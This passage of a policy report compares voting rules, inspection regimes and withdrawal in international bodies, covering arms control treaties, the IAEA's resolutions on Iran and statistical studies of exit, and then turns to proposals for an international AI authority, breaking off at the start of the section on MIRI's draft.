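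The nuclear powers wanted permanent seats on a council that might judge them. Other states refused, but under the treaty at least a third of each region's seats are filled using criteria that favour the nuclear powers, such as monitoring facilities, expertise and payments.

These concessions won signatures but not enough ratifications. China signed in September 1996 and has not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing, so the treaty is not in force and the Council has never voted on an inspection. The inspection rule is probably not the main reason for China's delay, since China has little incentive to ratify before the United States does.

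### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, despite serious accusations. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but did not ask for an inspection. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons.

The threat of inspection did not deter Syria from cheating, though it may deter some other countries. Supporters of the procedure can argue that it deters cheating without needing to be used.

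The risk of finding nothing is a more convincing explanation. A requesting state has to make a public accusation and supply the information behind it, which may reveal its intelligence sources. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, the host then has up to five days to clean up, because it can take 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, although they can monitor vehicles leaving it in the meantime. If the inspectors found no violation, the host could claim that they had cleared it, as China did after the search of the *Yinhe*.

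Governments may also fear retaliation. Any member can request an inspection of an American or Russian military laboratory, and neither country could easily gather the 31 votes needed to stop it. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a veto the treaty does not provide. Using it would breach the treaty, but other members could not force the United States to admit the inspectors.

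States also have less confrontational options that do not require one government to demand entry to another's territory. The OPCW has sent fact-finding missions to Syria with the government's consent, and it has visited Ukraine at Kyiv's request to analyse samples from the battlefield.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), an American law journal article, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. Instead, they launched air strikes a week later. A request would have tested the procedure and been easier to defend in law than the strikes. But it might not have produced evidence any sooner. An OPCW fact-finding team reached Damascus on 14 April but could not enter Douma for another week because of security problems, and a challenge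 inspection would have depended on the same Syrian and Russian forces for access.

Each of these explanations is probably partly right, and none involves the Council's voting rule. The rule makes it very hard for other governments to stop an inspection, but it does not make requesting one less politically damaging.

### Keeping secrets during an inspection

A red-light rule moves much of the dispute from the council to the site, where the host can restrict what inspectors see. The rules for these restrictions are called *managed access*. Under the chemical treaty, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for banned substances and related chemicals. It may also offer *random selective access*, in which inspectors choose a certain number of rooms to enter. The host cannot know in advance which rooms they will choose, so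 hiding something is risky even though most of the building stays closed to them.

Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection area can cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, and the host can declare up to 50 of these off limits, in blocks of no more than four. Israel had wanted broader rights to exclude sensitive facilities, and the United States had wanted full access with only rare exceptions.

Both treaties require a host that restricts access to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it has complied. The inspectors record how much access they received, but they cannot overrule the host on the spot. The consequences therefore depend largely on how other governments judge the restriction, and a host with many allies on the council has less to fear from a critical report. The same problem would arise in a data centre, where inspectors would need to check how an operator used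 its chips without learning its trade secrets.

### Equal quotas between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, gave each other a fixed number of inspections a year, so an inspection required no vote or accusation, and the host had no council to appeal to. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15 and finally 10, ending in 2001. The New START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each side 18 a year. Inspectors gave 32 hours' notice and named the base only after they arrived in the country.

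Unlike challenge inspections, the quota inspections under New START were used regularly. The United States and Russia carried out 328 before pausing them in March 2020 because of COVID-19, nearly their full quota every year. An inspection under a quota implies no accusation, so finding nothing embarrasses nobody. Each government also knew that if it obstructed a visit, the other could do the same.

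Reciprocal rights did not protect the New START inspections from a wider conflict. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western sanctions and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors from travelling, which the United States denied. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He accused Washington of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and said it was absurd to let Americans inspect them. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, but neither side could use inspections to check the other's compliance. The United States responded by withholding data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas.

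New START and its inspection quotas expired on 5 February 2026. Russia remained a party until then, although it had allowed no inspections for almost six years.

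## The veto on enforcement: from the Baruch Plan to Iran

Inspectors can report that a state has broken its nuclear obligations, but they cannot punish it. That power belongs mainly to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. In 1946 the United States proposed a system of atomic control that would have removed the veto on punishment, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal.

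### Baruch's proposal and Gromyko's reply

The UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven states then on the Security Council plus Canada, first met on 14 June 1946. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. Under his plan, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, and license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

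Baruch had adapted an earlier American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. If the Authority ran all the dangerous plants, a state that seized one would alert the others, who could then decide how to respond. Baruch wanted penalties fixed in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing a plant. The UN Charter allowed the Council to punish a state only if none of the five permanent members objected, so he asked for an exception limited to atomic energy. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the Commission. He argued that there would be no time for debate because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

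Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. He rejected the American plan on 24 July. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a Russian account, emphasises that the Authority would have decided by majority, outside the Council's control, and that the United States commanded the majority. The Soviet Union's only ally on the Commission was Poland. Council decisions then took seven of eleven votes, so without a veto Moscow would have needed three members besides Poland to block a penalty.

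The two governments also disagreed about who should act first. The American plan would have let the United States keep its bombs while other countries opened their uranium mines and laboratories. The Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States before there was a system to check what other countries were doing.

### Whether the veto was the real obstacle

Some American officials thought Baruch's demand was a mistake. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the earlier report, wrote in his memoirs that the provisions on punishment added nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly keep the Soviet Union from accepting it. Punishing a great power would probably mean war, whether or not the Council had voted for it.

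The Soviet position on the veto softened during the autumn. In December 1946 Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, said that the veto would not apply to the daily work of inspection once the Security Council had set up a control body, but would still apply to punishment. The Commission nevertheless adopted the American plan on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. OSTI, the US energy department's information office, attributes the abstention to Moscow's unwillingness to give up its veto, but notes that the stated reason was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan when it reached the Security Council in June 1948.

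Soviet records suggest that a compromise on the veto would not have been enough. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, discusses papers from Stalin's files. According to the introduction to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later. The American commitment was uncertain too. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that radical schemes for control can attract broad support, but that it may be tenuous and cynical.

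Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first, and no voting rule could have changed that. Failure was therefore already likely, and the dispute over the veto probably made it easier to explain in public.

### A majority to accuse, a veto on punishment

The IAEA's founders settled on a division close to the one Molotov had described. Under Article XII.C of the 1956 Statute, the Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, by simple majority as on most questions. The Board must report any breach to all members of the agency, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The American plan had named the same three recipients by the end of 1946, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, but it had also banned any veto to protect a wilful violator, whereas the Statute left the veto in place.

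The Board itself can cut off technical help, ask for the return of nuclear material the agency has supplied, and recommend that the General Conference suspend a member's rights. These penalties matter little to a country that has its own uranium and engineers.

The Security Council now has 15 members. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. An abstention does not count as a veto. Putting a subject on the agenda also takes nine votes, but no member can veto it. Russia or China can therefore block sanctions on an ally but cannot block a debate about it. A permanent member can also veto sanctions against itself.

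### The sanctions of 2006 to 2010

Iran's case first reached the Council after inspectors learned that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about two decades. In September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, including those of Russia and China. It reported Iran to the Council on 4 February 2006 by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions, and Russia and China voted in favour.

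The Security Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, which produces reactor fuel and, if taken further, material for bombs. Iran refused, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December and added more in 2007, 2008 and 2010. Russia and China voted for all six of the Council's main resolutions on Iran in those years.

Russia and China used the possibility of a veto to weaken the Security Council's measures against Iran. The first sanctions, for example, exempted equipment for reactors like the one Russia was building at Bushehr. But both governments accepted the result, and in September 2010 Russia went further than many observers had expected by cancelling the sale of advanced air defence missiles to Iran, citing the latest resolution. Iran kept enriching uranium throughout, so the sanctions did not achieve their immediate aim, though they probably helped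 to bring Iran to serious negotiations.

### Snapback

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. In return, the Council agreed to end its sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them.

The negotiators solved this by reversing the default. Resolution 2231, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), endorsed the deal and included a procedure known as *snapback*, which worked as follows:

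1. A state in the deal complained to the Council that another had seriously failed to keep its promises.
2. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If that resolution did not pass, the old sanctions returned automatically.

The resolution in the second step was an ordinary one, so it needed nine votes and any permanent member could veto it. The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions on its own, even if the other 14 members wanted to keep them lifted. A Russian or Chinese veto would only have helped to restore them. The WTO reversed its default for trade rulings in a similar way.

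Russia and China agreed to snapback because it made the end of sanctions possible. They risked little by setting this precedent, since snapback covered one country, could restore only penalties they had already approved, and was due to expire in October 2025.

States disputed who could use the procedure. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the Council took no action.

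Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, complained on 28 August 2025 that Iran had accumulated far more enriched uranium than the deal allowed. Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the American withdrawal. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later.

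The IAEA Board's November 2025 resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, confirms that the six Security Council resolutions applied again from 28 September 2025. Snapback had worked as its designers intended, since no veto could block the return of sanctions, but Russia and China called the outcome legally void and refused to recognise the sanctions. The UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, but nobody can enforce that duty against a permanent member, so snapback could not make China, Iran's largest oil customer, cut off trade.

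### Six votes in the Board

The Board passed six resolutions against Iran between June 2024 and September 2026. It votes behind closed doors, and most of the vote counts come from diplomats who spoke to reporters. The sources include The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024), UN Geneva (2025), the Associated Press (2025) and Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The official text of the June 2026 resolution gives the vote in a footnote.

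| Date | Main decision | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | Called on Iran to explain uranium traces and readmit inspectors it had barred | 20 | 2 | 12 | China, Russia |
| 21 November 2024 | Asked the Director General for a full assessment | 19 | 3 | 12 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
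| 20 November 2025 | Demanded an account of Iran's enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | China, Niger, Russia |
| 10 June 2026 | Demanded a full inventory and access | 21 | 3 | 10 | China, Niger, Russia |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | China, Niger, Russia |

The totals fall short of 35 because one or two members did not vote each time. Venezuela could not take part in June 2026, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that one member did not vote in September because it was behind on its dues.

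Every resolution received at least 86 per cent of the votes cast, but the Board does not count abstentions, and 19 votes are only just over half of its 35 seats. If the Board had required two-thirds of all its members, as CERN does to end a cooperation agreement, each resolution would have needed 24 votes. All six would have failed, including the one reporting Iran to the Council, which would have fallen one vote short.

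Support for the resolutions grew during the Board's 2025–26 term. The same 35 states sat on the Board for the last three votes. Between November 2025 and September 2026, votes in favour rose by four and abstentions fell by four, so about four governments seem to have lost patience with Iran. Support was still below the 26 votes that a resolution received in November 2022.

### When the Board found Iran in breach

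The IAEA Board's resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), "finds" that Iran's failures constitute non-compliance. Its resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only "recalls" this finding. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to bombed sites.

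Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the finding, and the United States soon joined in. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared places, mostly from before the early 2000s. Esmaeil Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, argued in September 2026 that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). That may answer the later complaints about access, but it cannot explain the finding, which came before the first attack.

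The Board took 15 months to report its finding to the Security Council, compared with about four months in 2005–06. In a joint statement published by the UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, the United States, France and Germany called reporting mandatory and said the Board had put it off five times to give Iran a chance to cooperate. The Statute sets no deadline for reporting. By the time the Board acted, snapback had already restored the old sanctions, and Russia and China could veto new ones, so the report added little beyond political pressure.

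### Iran's refusal of access

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the attacks of June 2025. In Cairo that September, it agreed on a way to resume inspections, but the arrangement stalled when the sanctions returned. Iran formally cancelled it after the Board's November resolution (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). It had responded similarly to earlier resolutions. After the November 2022 vote, for example, it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow, an underground site. Weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

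The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. When the Board met that November, Iran had still not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the 2025 attacks, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but it had not verified any for 17 months, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it had been due to visit for the first time on the day the 2025 attacks began.

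The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the November meeting and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

Iran told the agency that it would resume full safeguards when conditions allowed, but that talks could not proceed while President Trump was threatening further attacks. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that inspections depended on an end to the attacks and threats, and on credible assurances that they would not recur, according to *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026) from Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV. The Board cannot give such assurances on behalf of the United States, and the Security Council could not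 impose them because the United States could veto the resolution.

### Why Russia and China accept defeat in the Board

Critics of the veto can argue that it makes the Board's majority votes ineffective. In June 2011 the Board reported Syria to the Council over its suspected reactor by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council did nothing. In May 2022 the two countries vetoed new sanctions on North Korea that the other 13 members supported. Iran has lost nine Board votes since 2020, and inspectors now see far less of its programme than they did then.

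The war, more than the veto, has been the main obstacle to inspectors' access in Iran since June 2025, and removing the veto would not have ended it. The veto also did not keep the dispute peaceful. It stopped the Security Council from acting together, but Israel and the United States still used force on their own.

The argument for the veto is that Russia and China accept being outvoted in the Board because they can block enforcement in the Security Council. Both have kept their seats on the Board through all these defeats, much as the Soviet Union accepted a Board on which it and its allies held only three of 23 seats. Without a veto on enforcement, they would have more reason to demand one on the Board's findings, which would have let them block all six resolutions.

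The two rounds of sanctions on Iran offer some support for this view. Six resolutions that the Council adopted between 2006 and 2010 came back into force in 2025. Russia and China helped to write them and at least partly applied them the first time, but in 2025 they could not block the resolutions' return and refused to recognise them. This suggests that sanctions are more effective when the powers that could undermine them have agreed to them. The comparison is imperfect, because by 2025 Russia's relations with the West had collapsed over Ukraine and Iran had just been attacked. Russia and China might have ignored the restored sanctions even if they had kept the right to veto them.

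The veto better explains why rivals stayed in the system than whether the system worked. For Russia and China, losing votes on Iran is also a mild test by the standard of Downs and his co-authors, because the decisions bind Iran and not them. No nuclear body has used a majority vote to impose a serious penalty on a great power, so nobody knows whether a great power without a veto would stay and comply.

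## What statistical studies find about voting rules and withdrawal

Researchers cannot separate the effect of voting rules from the effects of a war or a change of government by studying a single case such as Iran's. Political scientists have tried to do so by recording the voting rules of hundreds of organisations and which members left.

### Which organisations choose which rule

In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) recorded the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations from 1944 to 2005, about 80 per cent of those from that period. They sorted the organisations into three classes by how each one's highest body decides ordinary business. Using a slightly updated version of this data, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, count 122 organisations with majority rule (46 per cent), 94 with unanimity (36 per cent) and 48 with weighted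 votes (18 per cent).

An organization's subject matter strongly predicts its voting rule. In Blake and Payton's model, being a bank or fund raises the probability of weighted votes by 76 percentage points, and regulating a commodity such as coffee raises it by 30 points. Dealing with security raises the probability of unanimity by 48 points. Having a major power among the founders raises the probability of weighted votes by only 8 points.

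Organisations with more founders are also less likely to adopt unanimity. For an organisation with none of these features, the probability is about a half with five founders, a quarter with 15 and close to zero with more than 40. The founders' level of democracy made no significant difference. Tallberg and Vikberg (2024), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, note that earlier research had also found little evidence that democracies and autocracies design organisations differently.

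The classification is crude. Each organisation gets one code, even if it uses several rules, as ITER does. The WTO counts as a majority body because its treaty allows majority votes, but its members act by consensus. Lockwood Payton (2010) argues in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* that governments bargain in "the shadow of the vote", which is a reason to code the written rule anyway. On this view, states that expect to lose a vote press for consensus, however powerful they are.

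### How often states leave

Withdrawal is rare. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) searched press reports and archives and found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. They found no increase in recent years. About half of the states that left later returned.

One estimate is that governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) count more than 120 threats and over 50 actual exits in regional organisations since 1945, which suggests that governments carry out a larger share of their threats there, unless many of those exits came without a threat. Threats can also work without an exit. In 2018 the United States announced it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won better postal rates, particularly in relation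 to China, and stayed.

According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, states are most likely to leave when they want different policies from the other members or are losing power relative to them. A declining state has reason to force a renegotiation while it still has leverage, whereas a rising one can wait. This would explain why the United States has left more bodies than China, whatever their voting rules. But the evidence on power is mixed. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*, found that changes in a state's military capabilities had no significant effect on withdrawal.

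Nationalism and populism do not consistently predict withdrawal either. Many nationalist governments stay in the organisations they criticise.

These counts include only formal exits, so they exclude members that keep their seats but stop paying, as the United States did at the IAEA in 1982. They are therefore better evidence about whether members stay than about the other three tests of commitment.

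### Whether majority rule drives members out

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild made the most direct test, using 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014 from data that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas compiled. Each of their roughly 162,000 observations is one state's membership of one organisation in one year. Their statistical model compares organisations that take binding decisions by majority with all others, and adjusts for factors such as the subject, the number of members and how far a state's votes in the UN General Assembly differ from those of its fellow members.

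Binding majority decisions more than doubled the predicted chance of withdrawal. The model's coefficient of 0.782 multiplies the odds by e<sup>0.782</sup>, or about 2.2. The standard error of 0.255 gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.3 to 3.6. The chance remains small. If a member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving each year, it has about a 5 per cent chance of leaving within 50 years. Multiplying the yearly odds by 2.2 raises that to about 10 per cent.

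The effect of binding majority votes on withdrawal is concentrated among democracies whose preferences differ from other members'. For strongly autocratic states, Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild could not distinguish it from zero. They attribute the difference to voters' ability to punish an elected government for accepting an unpopular decision. If they are right, binding majority votes are more likely to drive out the United States than China.

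The departure of the largest economy is much more strongly associated with exit. In the year after it leaves, the odds that another member leaves are about 20 times as high, though the estimate is imprecise. Most withdrawals are still isolated. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite the UN Industrial Development Organization as an exception, where eight states left between 2012 and 2017 after Britain did. They add that several states may leave because they share a grievance, not because another state left.

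Other results conflict. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild also found that withdrawal was more likely where states had given more authority to international staff and courts. In a related paper, *The tyranny of the majority?*, they used more detailed measures for major organisations and found the opposite, although majority decisions still made withdrawal more likely. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between an organisation's authority and exit. Part of the disagreement may come from how each pair defines authority, because a body can have strong enforcement powers and still require unanimity.

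International organisations in which members can be outvoted usually allow them to leave. Daßler and colleagues found exit clauses in 41 per cent of the founding treaties that require unanimity, 57 per cent of those with majority rule and 77 per cent of those with weighted votes. In a summary for The Loop, they write that exit clauses do not make withdrawal more likely and that vetoes have helped to keep dissatisfied states in. The WHO is one of 52 organisations in their data with majority rule and no exit clause.

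### Evidence on paying and complying

Like Maggi and Morelli, Blake and Payton expect unanimity to be best for compliance. They expect compliance to be lowest under weighted voting, because small members have little influence, although they also expect weighted voting to attract the large states an organisation most needs. Their argument about compliance is theoretical, and their data do not record whether states complied.

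*The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a World Inequality Lab working paper, finds that contributions to more democratic institutions such as the UN are progressive, meaning that richer countries pay proportionally more. It finds no sign that these institutions favour countries politically aligned with their main contributors. The paper argues that where payments bring votes, large economies gain influence more cheaply and can steer money towards preferred partners. Weighted votes may therefore encourage a large state to pay, but make the body less attractive to that state's rivals.

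### States choose their own rules

None of these studies assigned voting rules at random. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argue in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that governments design institutions to solve particular problems. Their predictions depend on how hard it is to agree on who gets what, how tempting it is to cheat, how many states are involved and how unequal they are, and how uncertain the future is. They predict that each member will have less control in a large body and that unequal contributors will have unequal votes. Blake and Payton's results on size and on banks fit these predictions.

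This account makes it hard to measure the effect of a voting rule. Governments can safely accept majority rule when they expect to agree, but insist on vetoes when they expect to quarrel. If members of a body with majority rule stay longer, their earlier agreement may explain both why they chose the rule and why they stayed. Koremenos and colleagues describe institutions as equilibria, in which rules and behaviour fit each other because members would otherwise abandon the institution. They warn that, to find a cause, researchers must look at the order in which things changed.

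A simple comparison of withdrawal under different voting rules can be biased in either direction. In the formal model of Daßler and colleagues, a dominant group of states offers weaker states terms for joining. If the weaker states expect large benefits, the dominant group offers them a right to leave but no veto, since they are unlikely to leave. If they expect small benefits, it has to offer a veto. Members with vetoes would then have less reason to stay, and the comparison would understate how much vetoes reduce withdrawal. Security organisations may cause it to overstate the effect, because they often require unanimity and states may be reluctant to leave organisations on which their survival could depend. Daßler and colleagues say that their link between voting rules and exit clauses is not causal.

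Researchers can statistically adjust only for differences they can measure. UN votes are a rough guide to whether two governments agree about vaccines or fusion research, and no dataset records what each government expected to gain when it joined.

The same problem affects compliance, as Downs and his co-authors argued. Koremenos and colleagues observe that states unwilling to accept the NPT's obligations generally do not sign it, rather than signing and cheating. Governments that accept the IMF's ban on restricting payments for trade impose fewer such restrictions than others. But they tend to accept the ban when they are ready to do without the restrictions, so economists and political scientists have disagreed about how much accepting it reduces restrictions.

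### Other explanations in the five bodies

These datasets exclude ICANN, one of the five bodies, because it has no member states. For each of the five, rivals' behaviour has plausible explanations that do not depend on the voting rule.

| Body | Rivals' record | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | The United States, Russia and China have stayed | Inspections mainly constrain other states, and all three can veto enforcement in the Security Council |
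| CERN | No rival of the Western allies has been a full member | Most members are allies, and outsiders can take part in experiments without joining |
| ITER | All three have stayed, with some late American payments | Shared technology, spending at home and the cost of leaving |
| ICANN | All three still use the common root | A separate root would cut a country's users off from others |
| WHO | China and Russia have stayed, and the United States has left | Light obligations make staying easy, while COVID-19 and domestic politics drove the American exit |

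Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* that investors and other governments may trust a state less after it withdraws, which gives members a reason to stay whatever the voting rule.

### Comparisons that survive

Some comparisons hold part of the background constant. The most useful is between Russia's position at CERN and at ITER after the invasion of Ukraine, because the country, the war and most of the European governments involved were the same. CERN's Council voted to end cooperation with Russia, while the other ITER members could not remove it. This is good evidence that voting rules affect whether others can force a rival out, but weaker evidence that they affect whether the rival wants to stay. ITER's need for Russian parts also complicates the comparison.

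In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the list included only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the country belongs. The country stayed in the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. It also kept its reserved seat at the IAEA and its vetoes at ITER, but left the WHO, where it had the same vote as every other member. This pattern within one administration fits the idea that powerful states stay where they have formal control. However, the UN and the World Bank are also more useful to the United States than most of the bodies on the list, and it did not mention voting weights in its complaints about the WHO.

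China has stayed in the IAEA with a reserved seat, in ITER with vetoes, in the IMF with a small share of the votes and in the WHO with an equal vote. This suggests that the voting rule has not determined whether China stays, at least while these bodies have asked little of it.

The Soviet Union left the WHO in 1949 and joined the IAEA in 1957. This does not show the value of a reserved seat, because Stalin had died in the meantime and Moscow was also returning to the WHO, whose voting rules had not changed. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the 1980s, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026, all under the same system of equal votes. Changes of government explain the timing of these moves better than a constant voting rule can.

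A stronger test would follow the same members before and after a change of voting rule, but Blake and Payton note that organisations very rarely replace one voting system with another. Intelsat offers a similar case from 1973, when the United States gave up its majority of the votes and remained a member, though most of the votes it lost did not go to rivals.

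## Voting rules in proposals for an international AI authority

One of the most detailed proposals for an international AI authority, from Forethought, copies Intelsat's early rules, which gave the United States a majority of the votes. It would begin with the United States and eight allies and let China join later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, would begin with the United States and China and give each a veto. Other writers would adapt the IAEA or CERN, and China has founded an organisation of its own.

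In the table, "no rule" marks a point on which the proposal's text gives none.

| Proposal | Members | Votes and thresholds | Who can block alone | Inspection | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | United States and eight allies; others can buy in | By shareholding; simple majority, or two-thirds for major decisions | United States | Oversight of large training runs, but no procedure | No rule |
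| MIRI's draft agreement | United States and China, then all other states | Unanimity in a Council of two | United States, China | Challenge inspections, if the Council approves | 12 months' notice |
| Treaty agency on IAEA lines | All states | Equal votes; no rule on thresholds | No rule | On the IAEA model | No rule |
| "CERN for AI" | Not specified | Equal votes; simple majority | Nobody | No rule | No rule |
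| China's World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories; open to all states | Equal votes; consensus, then two-thirds of those voting | Nobody | None | One year's notice |

### An American majority and eight allies

Forethought's plan is an unfinished research note with a draft treaty attached. Members would stop training frontier models on their own and pay for one shared project. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and eventually superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The note defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

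Five of the nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which make essential equipment or parts for the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join.

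The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Countries that keep to the project's training limits would receive 10 per cent, half divided equally and half by population. Governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes would be allocated by shareholding, but companies and individuals would have none, although AI companies could be contractors as well as shareholders. Only countries that provide more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board of governors.

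Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what values it must have, when to deploy it and whether to amend the treaty. Forethought gives two different rules for these. Its main proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds (six) of the nine founders, so any four allies could block a decision. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could pass a major decision without any of its eight allies if later investors with about 15% of the votes supported it.

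Forethought also leaves open whether shares without votes count towards the total. If companies bought the entire 23 per cent and only the other 77 per cent counted, the United States would have 67.5 per cent of the votes, enough to amend the treaty alone under the draft text. The same would happen in the project's early years if unsold shares did not count. A drafter could prevent this by defining the threshold as a share of all equity, including unsold and non-voting shares.

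Votes would not stop a government from seizing the data centres on its territory, so Forethought proposes physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt each model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, and split them among the nine founders so that unlocking them would require at least six. If each leader could use a kill switch alone, New Zealand would have a stronger veto than its few votes could give it. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept this, and suggests that each founder might instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

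Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations, and would have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Forethought does not specify who would inspect, how much notice they would give or what would happen if a government refused, and it gives no exit rule.

The treaty would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement, and permanent arrangements would replace it within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that came sooner. It sets no default if the members fail to agree on those arrangements. If the interim rules continued, the United States would have little reason to negotiate away its majority. It did so at Intelsat, but it would be giving up much more here.

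Forethought's note says its writer expects many of the details to be wrong. The writer has also become more hesitant about an international project since drafting the note, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

### Two governments with a veto each

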